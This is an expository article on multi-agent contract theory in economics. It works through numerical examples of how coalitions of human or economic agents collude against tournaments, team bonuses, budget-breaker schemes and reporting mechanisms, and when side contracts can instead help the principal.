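# Collusion and joint deviations by agents under multi-agent contracts

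## Contracts with several agents and the ways a group can break them

A multi-agent contract sets how one party, the principal, pays several others, the agents, for work that the principal cannot watch. The principal bases pay on a result it can see, such as a sale, a finished project or a ranking of the agents' output. Economists developed the theory from the late 1970s with employers and their staff in mind. *Multi-Agent Contract Design* (2023) lists later uses in crowdsourcing platforms, healthcare and blockchain smart contracts (programs that release payments automatically). *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) adds AI agents that carry out tasks for their users.

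The usual test of such a contract is that no agent would gain by departing from the principal's plan while all the others keep to it. A contract can pass this test and still fail when two or more agents depart from the plan together. This is called a joint deviation, and the group that makes it is called a coalition. Contracts vary widely in how vulnerable they are to joint deviations, depending mostly on what the principal can observe and what holds the agents to their agreement.

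### Hidden action and pay by results

A hidden action is a choice that the principal cannot observe, such as how hard an agent works. Hidden actions create an incentive problem called moral hazard, because the agent bears the cost of effort while the principal collects the benefit. Dütting and colleagues illustrate moral hazard with a single agent who has three options. Idleness costs the agent nothing and earns the principal nothing. Moderate effort costs 1 and earns the principal either 1 or 7, with equal probability. High effort costs 2 and earns the principal 7 with probability 5/6, and 1 otherwise. Both moderate and high effort can produce a 7, so the principal must base payment on the result rather than on effort.

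Suppose the principal pays 1 for the result worth 1 and 3 for the result worth 7. Moderate effort then earns the agent 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of effort. High effort earns 8/3 on average, or 2/3 after the cost. The agent therefore chooses moderate effort, and the principal keeps 2 on average. The best contract pays nothing for the result worth 1 and still pays 3 for the result worth 7. Both levels of effort now leave the agent with 1/2. By convention, an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, so the agent chooses high effort and the principal keeps 3.5 on average.

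Payments in these contracts may be zero but never negative, a restriction called limited liability. Without it, the principal could sell the agent the whole project for a fixed fee, which would in theory remove much of the difficulty. A contract is individually incentive compatible if no agent gains by changing their own action while the others keep to the plan.

The success signal is the observable result that pay depends on. In the example, it matches what the principal values, but the two can differ. For instance, a sales count can rise through orders that customers later cancel.

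With several agents, each one's best choice depends on what the others do, so the contract sets up a game among them. Contract theorists normally require the planned actions to be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing only its own action. Mookherjee (1984), in *Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents*, imposed this requirement when he extended the single-agent theory to many agents, and algorithmic work on teams still uses it. A game can have several Nash equilibria, and the algorithmic models generally assume that the agents settle on the one the principal likes best. That assumption is optimistic if the agents can talk to each other and prefer a different equilibrium.

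### A tournament between two agents

Two agents each choose to work, at a cost of 4, or shirk, at no cost. Each agent's output depends on their effort and on a shock common to both, such as the state of the market. The principal does not know the size of the shock, so high output could come from hard work or a good year. The shock cancels out of the difference between the two outputs, so the principal pays by comparing them. This is relative performance pay, and its best-known form is the tournament.

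*A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* studies a risk-neutral principal who can pay risk-averse agents through a tournament or through a separate contract for each agent. If there is no common shock, the best separate contracts beat the best tournament. The best tournament does better if the shock is diffuse enough, meaning that the principal has little idea of its size.

For simplicity, we assume no other randomness, so equal effort always gives equal output. If the outputs are equal, each agent earns 6. If they differ, the agent with the lower output gets 0 and the other gets a prize. The table gives each agent's pay minus cost for prizes of 6 and 11.

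| Actions | Prize of 6 (agent 1, agent 2) | Prize of 11 (agent 1, agent 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only agent 1 works | 2, 0 | 7, 0 |
| Both shirk | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |

With a prize of 6, both agents working is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent who shirks while the other works earns 0 instead of 2. Both shirking is also a Nash equilibrium, because an agent who works while the other shirks earns 2 instead of 6. The agents earn three times as much when both shirk, which the principal does not want, and the contract gives them no reason to avoid that equilibrium.

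Raising the prize to 11 makes working a dominant strategy, because an agent who works gets 2 instead of 0 if the other works, and 7 instead of 6 if the other shirks. The wage bill stays at 12, since the principal pays the prize only when one agent outperforms the other, which never happens under the plan. But the agents would still both be better off shirking, which would give each of them 6 instead of 2, so the larger prize has turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

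Goizueta Business School's *Tournament strategies* summarises two experiments by Lynn Hannan, Kristy Towry and Yue Zhang on tournaments in which the participants could observe each other's efforts. The experiments showed that such monitoring can either help participants to agree on low effort or sharpen the competition between them, so the payoffs alone are a poor guide to whether participants will collude.

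### Agreements that hold and agreements that unravel

How much the principal should worry about joint shirking depends on what holds the agents to their agreement. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) studies agents who can talk freely but cannot make binding agreements. A plan is a coalition-proof Nash equilibrium if no coalition has a self-enforcing joint deviation that benefits all its members. Self-enforcement is defined recursively. A deviation by one agent always qualifies, and a deviation by a larger group qualifies only if no smaller group within it could then gain from a further self-enforcing deviation.

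In the tournament with a prize of 6, two agents who agree to shirk get 6 each, and one who breaks the agreement gets 2. Neither gains by breaking it, so working is not coalition-proof, even though it is a Nash equilibrium. With a prize of 11, either agent can raise its payoff from 6 to 7 by working while the other shirks. The agreement therefore fails, and working is coalition-proof. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, prove more generally that if a game can be solved by eliminating dominated actions one after another, the remaining equilibrium is coalition-proof.

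Strong Nash equilibrium, which dates from 1959, is a stricter test. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) defines a plan as strong if no coalition can change its members' actions so that all of them gain while everyone outside the coalition plays as before. A deviation counts even if the coalition would later fall apart. Switching from working to joint shirking raises each agent's payoff from 2 to 6, so working fails this test at a prize of 11 as well as at a prize of 6.

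Moreno and Wooders think the strong version is too demanding. They argue that the possibility of joint shirking should not count against working if either agent would abandon the plan once the other agreed to it. That seems right for agents who can only talk, but it is much less convincing when something outside the game enforces their agreement, such as a contract between them or the prospect of meeting again in the next tournament.

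Changing the prizes does not help the principal, because the agents receive the pay for equal outputs whether both work or both shirk, and shirking saves each of them 4. So no contract based only on the difference in output can make working a strong Nash equilibrium here. The tournament was attractive because pay does not depend on anything that moves both outputs together, but this also means that a joint reduction in effort does not affect pay. To rule out such a reduction, the principal needs additional information.

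One weakness of the coalition-proof test is that in some games no plan passes it. Moreno and Wooders give a case with three players who each show heads or tails. If all three coins match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two; otherwise player 3 wins two and the others lose one each. Suppose players 1 and 2 show heads and player 3 shows tails. No player gains by changing alone, but players 1 and 2 can both switch to tails and win, and neither then wants to switch back. The same pair can also gain by deviating together from any other Nash equilibrium. The plan that does survive has players 1 and 2 act on a shared coin toss, showing both heads or both tails with equal probability, while player 3 picks at random. Everyone then expects to break even, and no coalition can improve on that. So it can matter whether a subgroup can randomise together in private.

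*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) defines a still stricter standard from computer science. A plan is k-resilient if no joint deviation by a coalition of up to k agents benefits even one of its members. A gain for one member is enough to violate the standard because that member might control the others or buy their cooperation.

### When agents can pay one another

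The analysis changes when agents can compensate each other for cooperating. A side payment is a transfer of money, resources or favours between agents that the principal did not arrange. A side contract is an agreement among agents about their actions and side payments. It is enforceable if breaking it can be punished.

With enforceable side payments, a joint deviation no longer has to benefit each member directly. The members only need to gain in total, because those who do well can compensate those who do badly. The principal's plan is therefore safe if the following holds for every coalition and every joint deviation open to it, with all outsiders keeping to the plan:

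*total expected pay − total cost of effort, under the plan ≥ total expected pay − total cost of effort, under the joint deviation*

The totals run over the members of the coalition. Side payments cancel out, since what one member pays another receives. If the inequality fails, and only then, there is a surplus that the members can divide so that each is better off. For a coalition of one, the condition is individual incentive compatibility. A contract is called collusion-proof if it leaves agents no profitable side contract. The condition assumes that agents care about expected money and can write side contracts without friction. An agent who dislikes risk, or who cannot tell what a partner has done, may turn down a side contract even when there is a surplus to divide.

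The tournament with a prize of 11 fails badly. Under the plan the two agents collect 12 and spend 8 on effort, for a total of 4. If both shirk, the total is 12. They also gain if only one of them works. The worker wins 11 and spends 4, and a transfer of 3.5 to the other agent splits the remaining 7 equally, so each gets 3.5 instead of 2. The larger prize was introduced to break up joint shirking, but it makes taking turns at winning worthwhile, because with a prize of 6 the same deal would have left only 2 to share.

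The agents can secure joint shirking with a simple side contract in which the winner of the tournament pays the loser 3. If the other agent shirks, working now yields 11 − 4 − 3 = 4, while shirking yields 6. If the other agent works, working yields 2 and shirking yields 3. Shirking is therefore the dominant strategy. Neither agent has to observe the other's effort, because the ranking that the principal uses to award the prize also shows who broke the agreement. Since both agents shirk, there is no winner and no money changes hands. The principal's prize of 11 looked free because nobody expected it to be paid, and the agents defeat it with a large transfer that they don't expect to pay either.

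### A team project

Tournaments need a separate measure of each agent's output. *Multi-Agent Contract Design* studies contracts of this general type, where the principal sees every agent's outcome. Many projects, however, produce only one joint result. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022) models this case with agents who each choose whether to exert effort and a project that either succeeds or fails. The principal promises each agent a share of the project's value if it succeeds, so the contract is linear.

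Two agents share a project that is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds. It succeeds with probability 0.9 if both work, 0.3 if one works, and 0 if neither does. Effort costs each agent 0.12. An agent who stops working while the other continues saves 0.12 and lowers the chance of success by 0.6, so the smallest bonus for success that keeps the agent working is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2. *Multi-Agent Contracts* gives the general formula for this bonus as the agent's cost divided by the agent's marginal contribution to the probability of success.

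| Actions | Probability of success | Pay minus cost (agent 1, agent 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.9 | 0.06, 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Only agent 1 works | 0.3 | −0.06, 0.06 | 0 |
| Neither works | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The principal pays out 0.4 on success and keeps 0.6, or 0.54 on average. Hiring only one agent would leave the principal 0.18 on average, since a lone worker adds only 0.3 to the chance of success and needs a bonus of 0.4. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, however, the best contract employs only one agent. Effort costs 0.25, and the project succeeds with probability 0.5 if one agent works and 0.75 if both do. When both work, each adds only 0.25 to the chance of success and so needs a bonus equal to the whole value of the project. Paying both would therefore cost the principal twice what success is worth.

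In the team project, too, both agents shirking is a second Nash equilibrium, because an agent who worked alone would lose 0.06. But here both agents prefer the plan, which gives them 0.06 each, to shirking, which gives them nothing. They might still shirk, not through collusion but because each expects the other to. The principal can guard against shirking by raising one agent's bonus to 0.4, enough to make working alone worthwhile. The other agent can then expect its partner to work and still needs a bonus of only 0.2. The bonuses now total 0.6, and the principal's expected share falls from 0.54 to 0.36.

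The plan passes every test for joint deviations so far. The agents' total is 0.12 if both work and 0 otherwise, so even enforceable side payments cannot make shirking attractive. The same reasoning applies with other numbers, provided that more effort never lowers the chance of success. Suppose a bonus on a shared result is just large enough to keep each agent from shirking alone. When a group stops working, the chance of success falls by at least as much as when any one member stops. Each member therefore loses at least as much expected bonus as in a solitary deviation, for the same saving in effort. The team bonus thus protects against group shirking in a way the tournament does not, because the agents cannot all slacken without affecting the shared result.

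### Shirking together, swapping work and faking success

That protection has limits because a group can do more than shirk together. Two other kinds of joint deviation are replacing one agent's work with another's and faking the success signal.

Shirking together is the tournament's problem. It pays when the success signal looks the same, or nearly so, whether everyone works or nobody does.

In a replacement, one agent does work that another is paid to do. Suppose that in the team project agent 1 can also do agent 2's part, though less well, at an extra cost of 0.02, and that the project then succeeds with probability 0.7. Together the agents expect 0.28 in bonuses and spend 0.14 on effort, which leaves them 0.14, compared with 0.12 if both work. Agent 1 would refuse the swap without a side payment, because agent 2 would get the whole 0.14. A side payment of 0.07 from agent 2 to agent 1 leaves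 each with 0.07 instead of 0.06. The principal's expected share falls from 0.54 to 0.42, and the principal cannot tell a success under the swap from one that both agents worked for. The principal would lose nothing if agent 1 alone did the job as well as the pair.

*Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection* (2021) models collusion partly as this kind of deal. When the two agents are of different types, the higher-type agent does all the work, exerting the effort it would if it were alone, and pays the idle agent a fraction of the expected wage. The fraction has to be large enough for the idle agent to accept and small enough for the working agent to offer, and for some pairs of agents no such fraction exists. The threat of replacement therefore depends on how the agents' abilities compare, which the principal may not know.

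Agents fake success when they produce the signal without the value it is meant to indicate. Single agents do this too, but joint faking is harder to guard against when it requires several agents, for example because one reports the work as finished and the other confirms it. In the team project with its bonus of 0.2 each, suppose that the two agents can together produce a false success signal with certainty, at a combined cost of F, without doing the work, but that neither can do so alone. The contract remains individually incentive compatible, because neither agent has a new option worth taking alone. If they fake success together, the principal pays 0.4 and gets nothing in return, while the pair collects 0.4 − F instead of 0.12. The two agents therefore gain from faking whenever F is below 0.28.

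Raising the bonus, the natural response to shirking, strengthens the incentive to fake. With a bonus of b each, the pair earns 1.8b − 0.24 from honest work, which succeeds nine times in ten, and 2b − F from faking. Faking earns more when F is below 0.24 + 0.2b, a threshold that rises with the bonus.

Joint faking also differs from joint shirking in the tournament with a prize of 11, where each agent was tempted to betray the other. If the agents split the cost of the fake equally, neither gains by leaving. An agent who pulls out loses the whole bonus, because the fake fails and nobody has done the work, and one who starts working alone loses 0.06. When F is below 0.28, honest work is no longer even coalition-proof, and the two agents can abandon it without a side payment or an enforceable contract, as long as they can talk to each other.

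## Team bonuses and tournaments in the 1980s, and the first collusion objections

The team project above belonged to a principal, who kept whatever the agents did not receive. Partners who own a business jointly have no principal and divide all the output among themselves. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that no way of dividing it gets efficient work from every partner when nobody can observe anyone else's effort. He proposed having an outsider collect a penalty from the whole team if output falls short. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) pointed out that this outsider could profit by bribing one of the partners to shirk.

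### Why sharing the output is not enough

Suppose agent i chooses an effort aᵢ at a cost vᵢ(aᵢ), and everyone's efforts together produce an output x. Effort is efficient when a little more of it would add exactly as much to output as it costs:

*∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)*

An agent cares about pay, however, rather than output. If agent i receives sᵢ(x) when output is x, the agent stops where a little more effort would add as much to their own pay as it costs:

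*sᵢ′(x) × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)*

The two conditions agree only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, meaning each agent's pay rises by 1 whenever output rises by 1. Total pay for n agents must then rise by n, but partners who share out exactly what they produce have only 1 more to distribute. This argument assumes smooth sharing rules. Holmström's theorem also covers rules with jumps, and Border (2004) fills in the gaps in the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*.

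The same conflict appears with three agents who each either work, at a cost of 6, or shirk. Output is 30 if all three work and 20 if one of them shirks. If they split the output equally, each agent gets 10 and nets 4 when all three work, while an agent who shirks alone gets a third of 20, or about 6.7, at no cost. Unequal shares don't help. To keep an agent working, the agent's pay must fall by at least 6 when output falls from 30 to 20. The three agents' pay would have to fall by at least 18 in total, but output falls by only 10.

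In a large group, an individual's share of any improvement can be tiny. In *階層組織の失敗*, a Japanese review of this debate, 鵜野 (2024) gives the example of the bonus plan that Du Pont announced for its fibres division in 1988. If a marketing specialist saved the division $10,000 and half of that went into a bonus pool for 20,000 employees, her bonus would rise by 25 cents.

### The outsider and the bribe

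Holmström's remedy is to stop paying out everything the team produces. In the example, each agent receives 10 if output reaches 30 and nothing otherwise. An agent who shirks saves 6 but loses 10, so all three work without supervision.

The partners cannot run this scheme alone. If they produce 20, they would rather share it than throw it away, and if they expect to share it, each again has a reason to shirk. They therefore promise any output that falls short of the target to an outsider, who does none of the work and has no reason to renegotiate. Economists call this outsider a budget breaker.

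In *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) argue that firms use such schemes less than active supervision, even though supervision costs more, because the outsider gains when the team fails. In the example, the outsider gets nothing if everyone works and 20 if one agent shirks. If the outsider pays agent 3 a bribe of 5 to shirk, agent 3 gets 5 instead of a net 4, and the outsider keeps 15 instead of 0. Agents 1 and 2 each spend 6 on effort and receive nothing.

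In Eswaran and Kotwal's own version, the agent can vary effort finely and holds back just enough to miss the target. This saves the agent almost no effort, so the bribe has to replace the lost pay. If output is 29, a bribe of 11 is enough and the outsider keeps 18. The outsider therefore gains more from a near miss than from an obvious failure.

The deal does need some way to keep both sides to it. An agent paid the 5 in advance can work anyway and end up with 9, while an outsider who promises to pay later can keep the whole 20. But the outsider needs an understanding with only one agent, and the output shows whether that agent kept to it.

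Any contract that pays according to total output and makes all three agents work leaves room for a bribe, as long as the outsider receives what the agents don't. Agents 1 and 2 must each lose at least 6 when output falls from 30 to 20, since otherwise they would shirk themselves. If agent 3 shirks, they therefore lose at least 12 in total, which goes to agent 3 and the outsider. Output falls by 10, but agent 3 saves 6 in effort, so agent 3 and the outsider together gain at least 12 − 10 + 6 = 8.

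The lecture notes *Moral Hazard* describe another version of the remedy that has no abrupt penalty. Each agent pays the outsider a fixed sum and then receives the value of the whole output. With a fixed sum of 20, an agent who works nets 30 − 20 − 6 = 4, as before, and an agent who shirks nets 0. The outsider receives the output plus 60 from the agents, and pays out three times the output. This leaves the outsider with 0 when output is 30 and with 20 when output is 20, so the bribe of 5 works here too.

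A team can sometimes do without the outsider if the output reveals who shirked. The same notes credit this idea to Legros and Matthews. Suppose output is 20 when agent 1 or agent 2 shirks but 19 when agent 3 does. The team can give an output of 20 entirely to agent 3, who cannot have shirked, and split an output of 19 between the other two. Nobody gains by shirking alone. But agent 3 is now in the outsider's position and can pay agent 1 to shirk. With a bribe of 5, agent 3 gets 20 − 6 − 5 = 9 instead of 4, and agent 1 gets 5 instead of 4.

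### Replies to the bribery objection

Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, designed a payment scheme that gives the outsider no reason to cheat. 鵜野 sets out Gaynor's case and Hammond and Miller's 1992 rebuttal.

Gaynor first questioned the assumption that only the outsider sees the team's output. Holmström's model contains no luck, so agents who see an output below 30 know that someone has shirked and can suspect a bribe. They could announce in advance that they will dismiss the outsider in that case and give the leftover output to charity. Hammond and Miller replied that agents with this much power could also take the leftover output for themselves, which would undo the group penalty. They added that workers in most firms cannot dismiss their boss. Gaynor's argument is weaker still if output depends partly on luck, because a missed target might then be due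 to a broken machine rather than a bribe.

Whether workers can see the result depends on the firm. At Du Pont, a union representative asked how employees could check that the division had reached its profit target. Managers had some freedom to move profits between years. Hammond and Miller accepted that a small team may be able to see its own output, but thought that managers of a large company would usually know more than the workers.

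Gaynor also suggested paying the outsider a fixed fee. In the example, each agent could receive 9 for an output of 30, and the outsider could receive 3 regardless of output, so the outsider would no longer gain from failure. But if output is 20 and the agents get nothing, 17 is left over after the fee, and whoever receives it gains from failure and so has a reason to bribe an agent. Hammond and Miller argued that this applies even to a charity. Destroying the money would remove the motive, if the agents could be trusted not to share it instead. An outsider on a fixed fee also has little reason to check the output carefully.

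Competition for the outsider's job might help, since rivals could offer to do it for less than an outsider who profits from failures, making a reputation for honesty worth keeping. Hammond and Miller argued that this incentive disappears if everyone knows when the job will end. In the last year, the outsider has no future job to lose and arranges a bribe. The agents foresee this and plan to dismiss the outsider before that year, which makes the previous year the last one, and the same reasoning applies back to the start. The argument is much weaker if the end date is uncertain or the agents don't reason that far ahead.

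In a later reply, *Contracting with Third Parties*, Baliga and Sjöström (2009) agree that the outsider is useless if the contract depends on output alone. They restore the outsider's role with secret messages and payments, including a way for the outsider to report an agent who has agreed to collude.

### How comparison filters out luck

When agents have separate outputs, the principal can pay them based on how those outputs compare, as in the tournament above. In the working-paper version of his article, Holmström (1981) wrote that "competition per se is worthless" and that relative pay helps only by extracting information.

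In Lazear and Rosen's 1981 tournament model, as *Moral Hazard* presents it, two agents compete for a prize W, and each one's output is effort plus independent luck. Let h(0) be the rate at which extra effort raises an agent's chance of winning when both try equally hard. Each agent then chooses the effort at which W × h(0) equals the marginal cost of effort. Since each extra unit of output is worth 1, the efficient prize is W = 1/h(0). If each agent's luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and 5, h(0) is 1/10 and the prize is 10. For risk-neutral agents, the tournament does exactly as well as paying each of them by output.

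Comparing agents is useful when the same luck affects them all, which is also why tournaments did well under a large common shock in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, gives a simple model of this. Suppose half the time conditions are so good that two agents both succeed, whatever they do. Otherwise each succeeds independently, with probability 0.8 if they work and 0.4 if they shirk. Working costs an agent 1.

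Overall, working raises an agent's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.9. A principal who rewards each agent's own success must therefore pay a bonus of 5, which costs 4.5 per agent on average. The principal can instead pay an agent only for succeeding when the other fails. This never happens in good conditions, so the principal no longer pays for shared luck. The bonus must then be 25, but agents earn it so rarely that it costs only 2 per agent on average. The table shows each agent's expected pay minus the cost of effort.

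| Actions | Individual bonus of 5 (agent 1, agent 2) | Relative bonus of 25 (agent 1, agent 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 3.5, 3.5 | 1, 1 |
| Only agent 1 works | 3.5, 3.5 | 5, 1 |
| Both shirk | 3.5, 3.5 | 3, 3 |

The individual bonus gives the agents no reason to collude. Under the relative bonus, they triple their payoff if both shirk, because each agent's failures help the other earn the bonus. The principal then pays 3 per agent instead of 2 and gets worse results. An agent who agrees to shirk but then works gets 5 instead of 3, so the agents would need a way to enforce the agreement. The principal saves 2.5 per agent only if they can't enforce it.

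Agents' outputs are often affected by shocks that are only partly shared. In the *Moral Hazard* model, each agent's output equals effort, plus the agent's own shock, plus α times the other agent's shock. The agents dislike risk, and each receives a fixed wage plus v for every unit of their own output and u for every unit of the other's. The principal sets u = −2αv/(1 + α²) to minimize the risk in each agent's pay. If both agents reduce effort by one unit, each loses v + u in pay. The table gives the best contract when the product of risk aversion, the cost coefficient of effort and the variance of the shocks is 1.

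| α | Pay for own output, v | Pay for other's output, u | Pay lost when both reduce effort by 1, v + u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.55 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

As the agents' luck becomes more similar, comparing them removes more of the risk, so the principal can give each a stronger incentive to work. But as in the tournament above, the comparison also hides joint shirking, and hides it completely when α is 1.

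Collusion is harder in a large group. Nalebuff and Stiglitz find that with enough agents, the best scheme may depend only on each agent's own output and the group average. A few agents who slacken together barely change the average, so shirking would benefit them only if most of the group joined in.

### A second equilibrium that the agents prefer

In the tournament with a prize of 6, the agents could settle on shirking without any enforcement, because shirking was a second equilibrium that left them better off. Mookherjee pointed out that even the cheapest contract that makes working a Nash equilibrium can have a second equilibrium that the agents prefer.

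Glover illustrates this with two agents whose outputs are related in a more complicated way. Working costs an agent 1, and the principal pays an agent 10 for succeeding while the other fails. Each agent has a 0.1 chance of being the only one to succeed if both work, and the same chance if both shirk. If only one works, the chance is 0.15 for the worker and 0 for the shirker.

| Actions | Expected pay minus cost (agent 1, agent 2) |
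|---|---|
| Both work | 0, 0 |
| Only agent 1 works | 0.5, 0 |
| Both shirk | 1, 1 |

Both working and both shirking are equilibria. An agent whose partner works gains nothing by shirking, and an agent whose partner shirks gets 1 by shirking but only 0.5 by working. The principal pays 2 on average in either equilibrium, but the expected number of successes is 1.4 when both work and 1 when both shirk.

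In 1984, Demski and Sappington found a similar problem with contracts for two agents whose production was linked. *Stopping agents from "cheating"* (1988) started from their example.

The principal can eliminate the second equilibrium by raising the bonus to slightly more than 20. That makes working a dominant strategy, but the average wage bill doubles from 2 to 4. Like the prize of 11 in the tournament, the larger bonus doesn't protect against a side contract, because the agents would get about 2 each if both shirked and 1 each if both worked.

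Glover shows that the principal can also use audits of the agents' efforts. The best such contract pays an agent most when the audits suggest that the agent worked and the partner shirked. The partner's audit provides no information about the agent's own effort, but it lets the principal concentrate the reward on cases where the agents may have settled on shirking.

### Paying agents to report on each other

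Ma (1988) proposed a different remedy in *Unique Implementation of Incentive Contracts with Many Agents*. If the agents can observe each other's actions, the principal can add a reporting stage that makes the efficient efforts the only equilibrium. Moore and Repullo (1988) showed in *Subgame Perfect Implementation* that games with at most three stages can do this in a wide range of economic problems.

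A simple game illustrates the idea, although it is not Ma's own mechanism. It uses the probabilities from the last example, in which an agent who works succeeds at least 65% of the time and an agent who shirks succeeds half the time.

1. Each agent works, at a cost of 1, or shirks. Each then sees what the other did.
2. Each agent either stays silent or reports to the principal that the other shirked.
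3. The principal sees both outputs and pays each agent 4, minus 2 if the other agent reported them. Anyone who makes a report also takes a bet on the other agent's output, winning 3 if that agent fails and losing 2 if that agent succeeds.

The bet makes honest reporting worthwhile. If the other agent shirked, it yields 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average. If the other agent worked, it loses at least 0.25. Each agent therefore reports the other only if the other shirked. Knowing this, an agent expects 4 − 1 = 3 from working and 4 − 2 = 2 from shirking. If the other agent shirks, the bet adds 0.5 in either case. Both agents therefore work, and neither makes a report. The principal can also run the game more cheaply, since the deduction only has to exceed 1 and the bets can be very small.

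Now suppose the agents can make a side contract. They agree that both will shirk and stay silent, which gives them 4 each instead of 3. Each is tempted to report the other and gain 0.5, so they also agree that whoever reports must pay the other 1. Reporting now loses 0.5 on average, so both stay silent. A report is easy to detect because the accused agent's pay falls by 2.

The principal could raise the reward for reporting, but the agents could raise the penalty for breaking their agreement. If the reward exceeded the deduction, the agents could do even better by shirking and reporting each other. The game has only one equilibrium because each agent decides separately what to report. Baliga and Sjöström note that much of classical contract theory assumed side contracts were impossible.

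Ma also used a multi-stage game to cover agents who cannot observe each other. According to Glover, this works if every combination of efforts leads to a different distribution of results. Glover criticizes the typical mechanisms in this literature as hard to relate to real institutions, because some allow an infinite range of messages and some remove unwanted equilibria only by leaving agents with no best response.

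Arya and Glover proposed a simpler scheme in 1995, in which agents forecast their own results. Glover applies it to the example with the 10 bonus. The principal pays 0.1 for a correct forecast of success and 0.12 for a correct forecast of failure. An agent does best to forecast success after working and failure after shirking, so the forecast reveals which the agent did. The bonus for being the only one to succeed is 10.1 if the other agent forecasts success and 20.1 if the other forecasts failure. Once both agents expect honest forecasts, each does better by working, whatever the other does. Each nets 0.08, so the principal pays barely more than under the original contract.

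This scheme is also vulnerable to a side contract, and the agents don't have to lie. If both shirk and confess, each confession raises the other agent's bonus, and each agent gets 2.07 instead of 0.08. An agent who breaks the agreement by working and forecasting success would get 2.08. If the agents can see each other's forecasts, they can enforce the agreement by each promising to pay 0.02 if they forecast success.

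## When agreements among agents help the principal: results of 1990 to 1993

Agents who can see each other's work can hold each other to promises. This lets them agree to shirk, which is how side contracts defeat the reporting schemes of the 1980s, but it also lets them agree to work. Between 1990 and 1993 several economists showed that a principal who relies on agreements to work can sometimes get the same effort for less money.

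### A cheaper bonus for the team project

The team project succeeds with probability 0.9 if both agents work and 0.3 if only one does. Working costs each agent 0.12. To motivate them separately, the principal must offer each a bonus of 0.2 for success, or 0.4 in total.

Now suppose the agents can see each other's effort and enforce a side contract. They will choose whatever gives them the most in total. If the bonuses for success add up to B, their options are:

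- both work: 0.9B − 0.24
- one works: 0.3B − 0.12
- neither works: 0

The agents together prefer both working to one working if B is at least 0.2, and to neither working if B is at least 0.24/0.9, or about 0.267. A total bonus of 0.267 is therefore enough to make both work, and the principal keeps 0.66 on average instead of 0.54.

The saving arises because an agent who shirks lowers the partner's expected bonus as well as their own. Agents who decide together count both losses, so smaller bonuses are enough to deter shirking than when each agent decides alone and ignores the partner's loss.

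The principal's gain of 0.12 is what the agents used to earn above their costs. They now only cover their costs, so they would rather the principal did not know that they can enforce agreements.

If the agents can't enforce their agreement, the lower bonus of 0.133 each fails, because an agent who shirks alone saves 0.12 in effort and loses only 0.6 × 0.133 = 0.08 in expected bonus. Both then shirk, and the principal gets nothing instead of 0.54. The principal should therefore switch to the lower bonus only if the chance that the agents can enforce their agreement is above 0.54/0.66, or about 82%. Any penalty above 0.04 is enough to enforce it, since that exceeds the gain from shirking.

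### Competition or shared risk

The agents in the team project don't mind risk, and the principal saves money only because limited liability had left the agents a surplus. Holmström and Milgrom (1990), in *Regulating trade among agents*, study agents who dislike risk and so demand extra pay, called a risk premium, when their pay depends partly on luck. Itoh (1991), in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, restates the comparison in a simple linear model.

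Two identical agents each produce an output equal to their effort plus luck. Luck is normally distributed with variance σ², and the two agents' luck has correlation ρ, between 0 and 1. Each agent has constant risk aversion r, so the risk premium for an uncertain payment is r/2 times its variance, regardless of the agent's wealth. The principal wants a level of effort that an agent will supply only if an extra unit of output earns the agent v.

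If the agents act separately, the principal pays each one v per unit of their own output and u per unit of the other's. The variance of an agent's pay is σ²(v² + u² + 2ρuv). It is smallest when u = −ρv, so that an agent earns less when the other does well. The two premiums then add up to

*rσ²v²(1 − ρ²)*

If the agents can observe and enforce each other's effort, they care about what the pair earns. The principal can pay each agent v/2 per unit of either output, because the pair still receives v for every unit. Each agent's pay has a variance of (v/2)² × 2σ²(1 + ρ), and the two premiums add up to

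*rσ²v²(1 + ρ)/2*

Dividing both totals by rσ²v²(1 + ρ) leaves 1 − ρ for competition and 1/2 for cooperation. Cooperation is therefore cheaper when ρ is below 1/2.

| Correlation of luck, ρ | Competing agents, 1 − ρ² | Cooperating agents, (1 + ρ)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Comparing the agents' results removes only the luck they share. Splitting the pay averages out their separate luck, so it helps most when their luck is independent, in which case it halves the risk premium.

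Itoh's formula for the best competitive contract contains the same factor, 1 − ρ², and he proves that a cut-off exists but does not give its value. The lecture notes *Moral Hazard* also find a cut-off, treating the cooperating pair as a single agent whose risk tolerance is the sum of the two agents' tolerances. The cut-off is 1/2 for identical agents. It rises to 0.625 if one agent is three times as risk-averse as the other and the principal wants equal effort from both, because the less risk-averse agent can take on most of the risk. According to Itoh, *Cooperation versus Competition in Agency* (Ramakrishnan and Thakor, 1991) finds a related result using a different model.

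The lower premium also makes stronger incentives worthwhile. Suppose effort a costs a²/2, luck is independent and rσ² = 1. The principal's best choice of v is then 1/2 for separate agents and 2/3 for cooperating ones. Effort rises by a third, and so does the principal's profit per agent, from 0.25 to 0.33.

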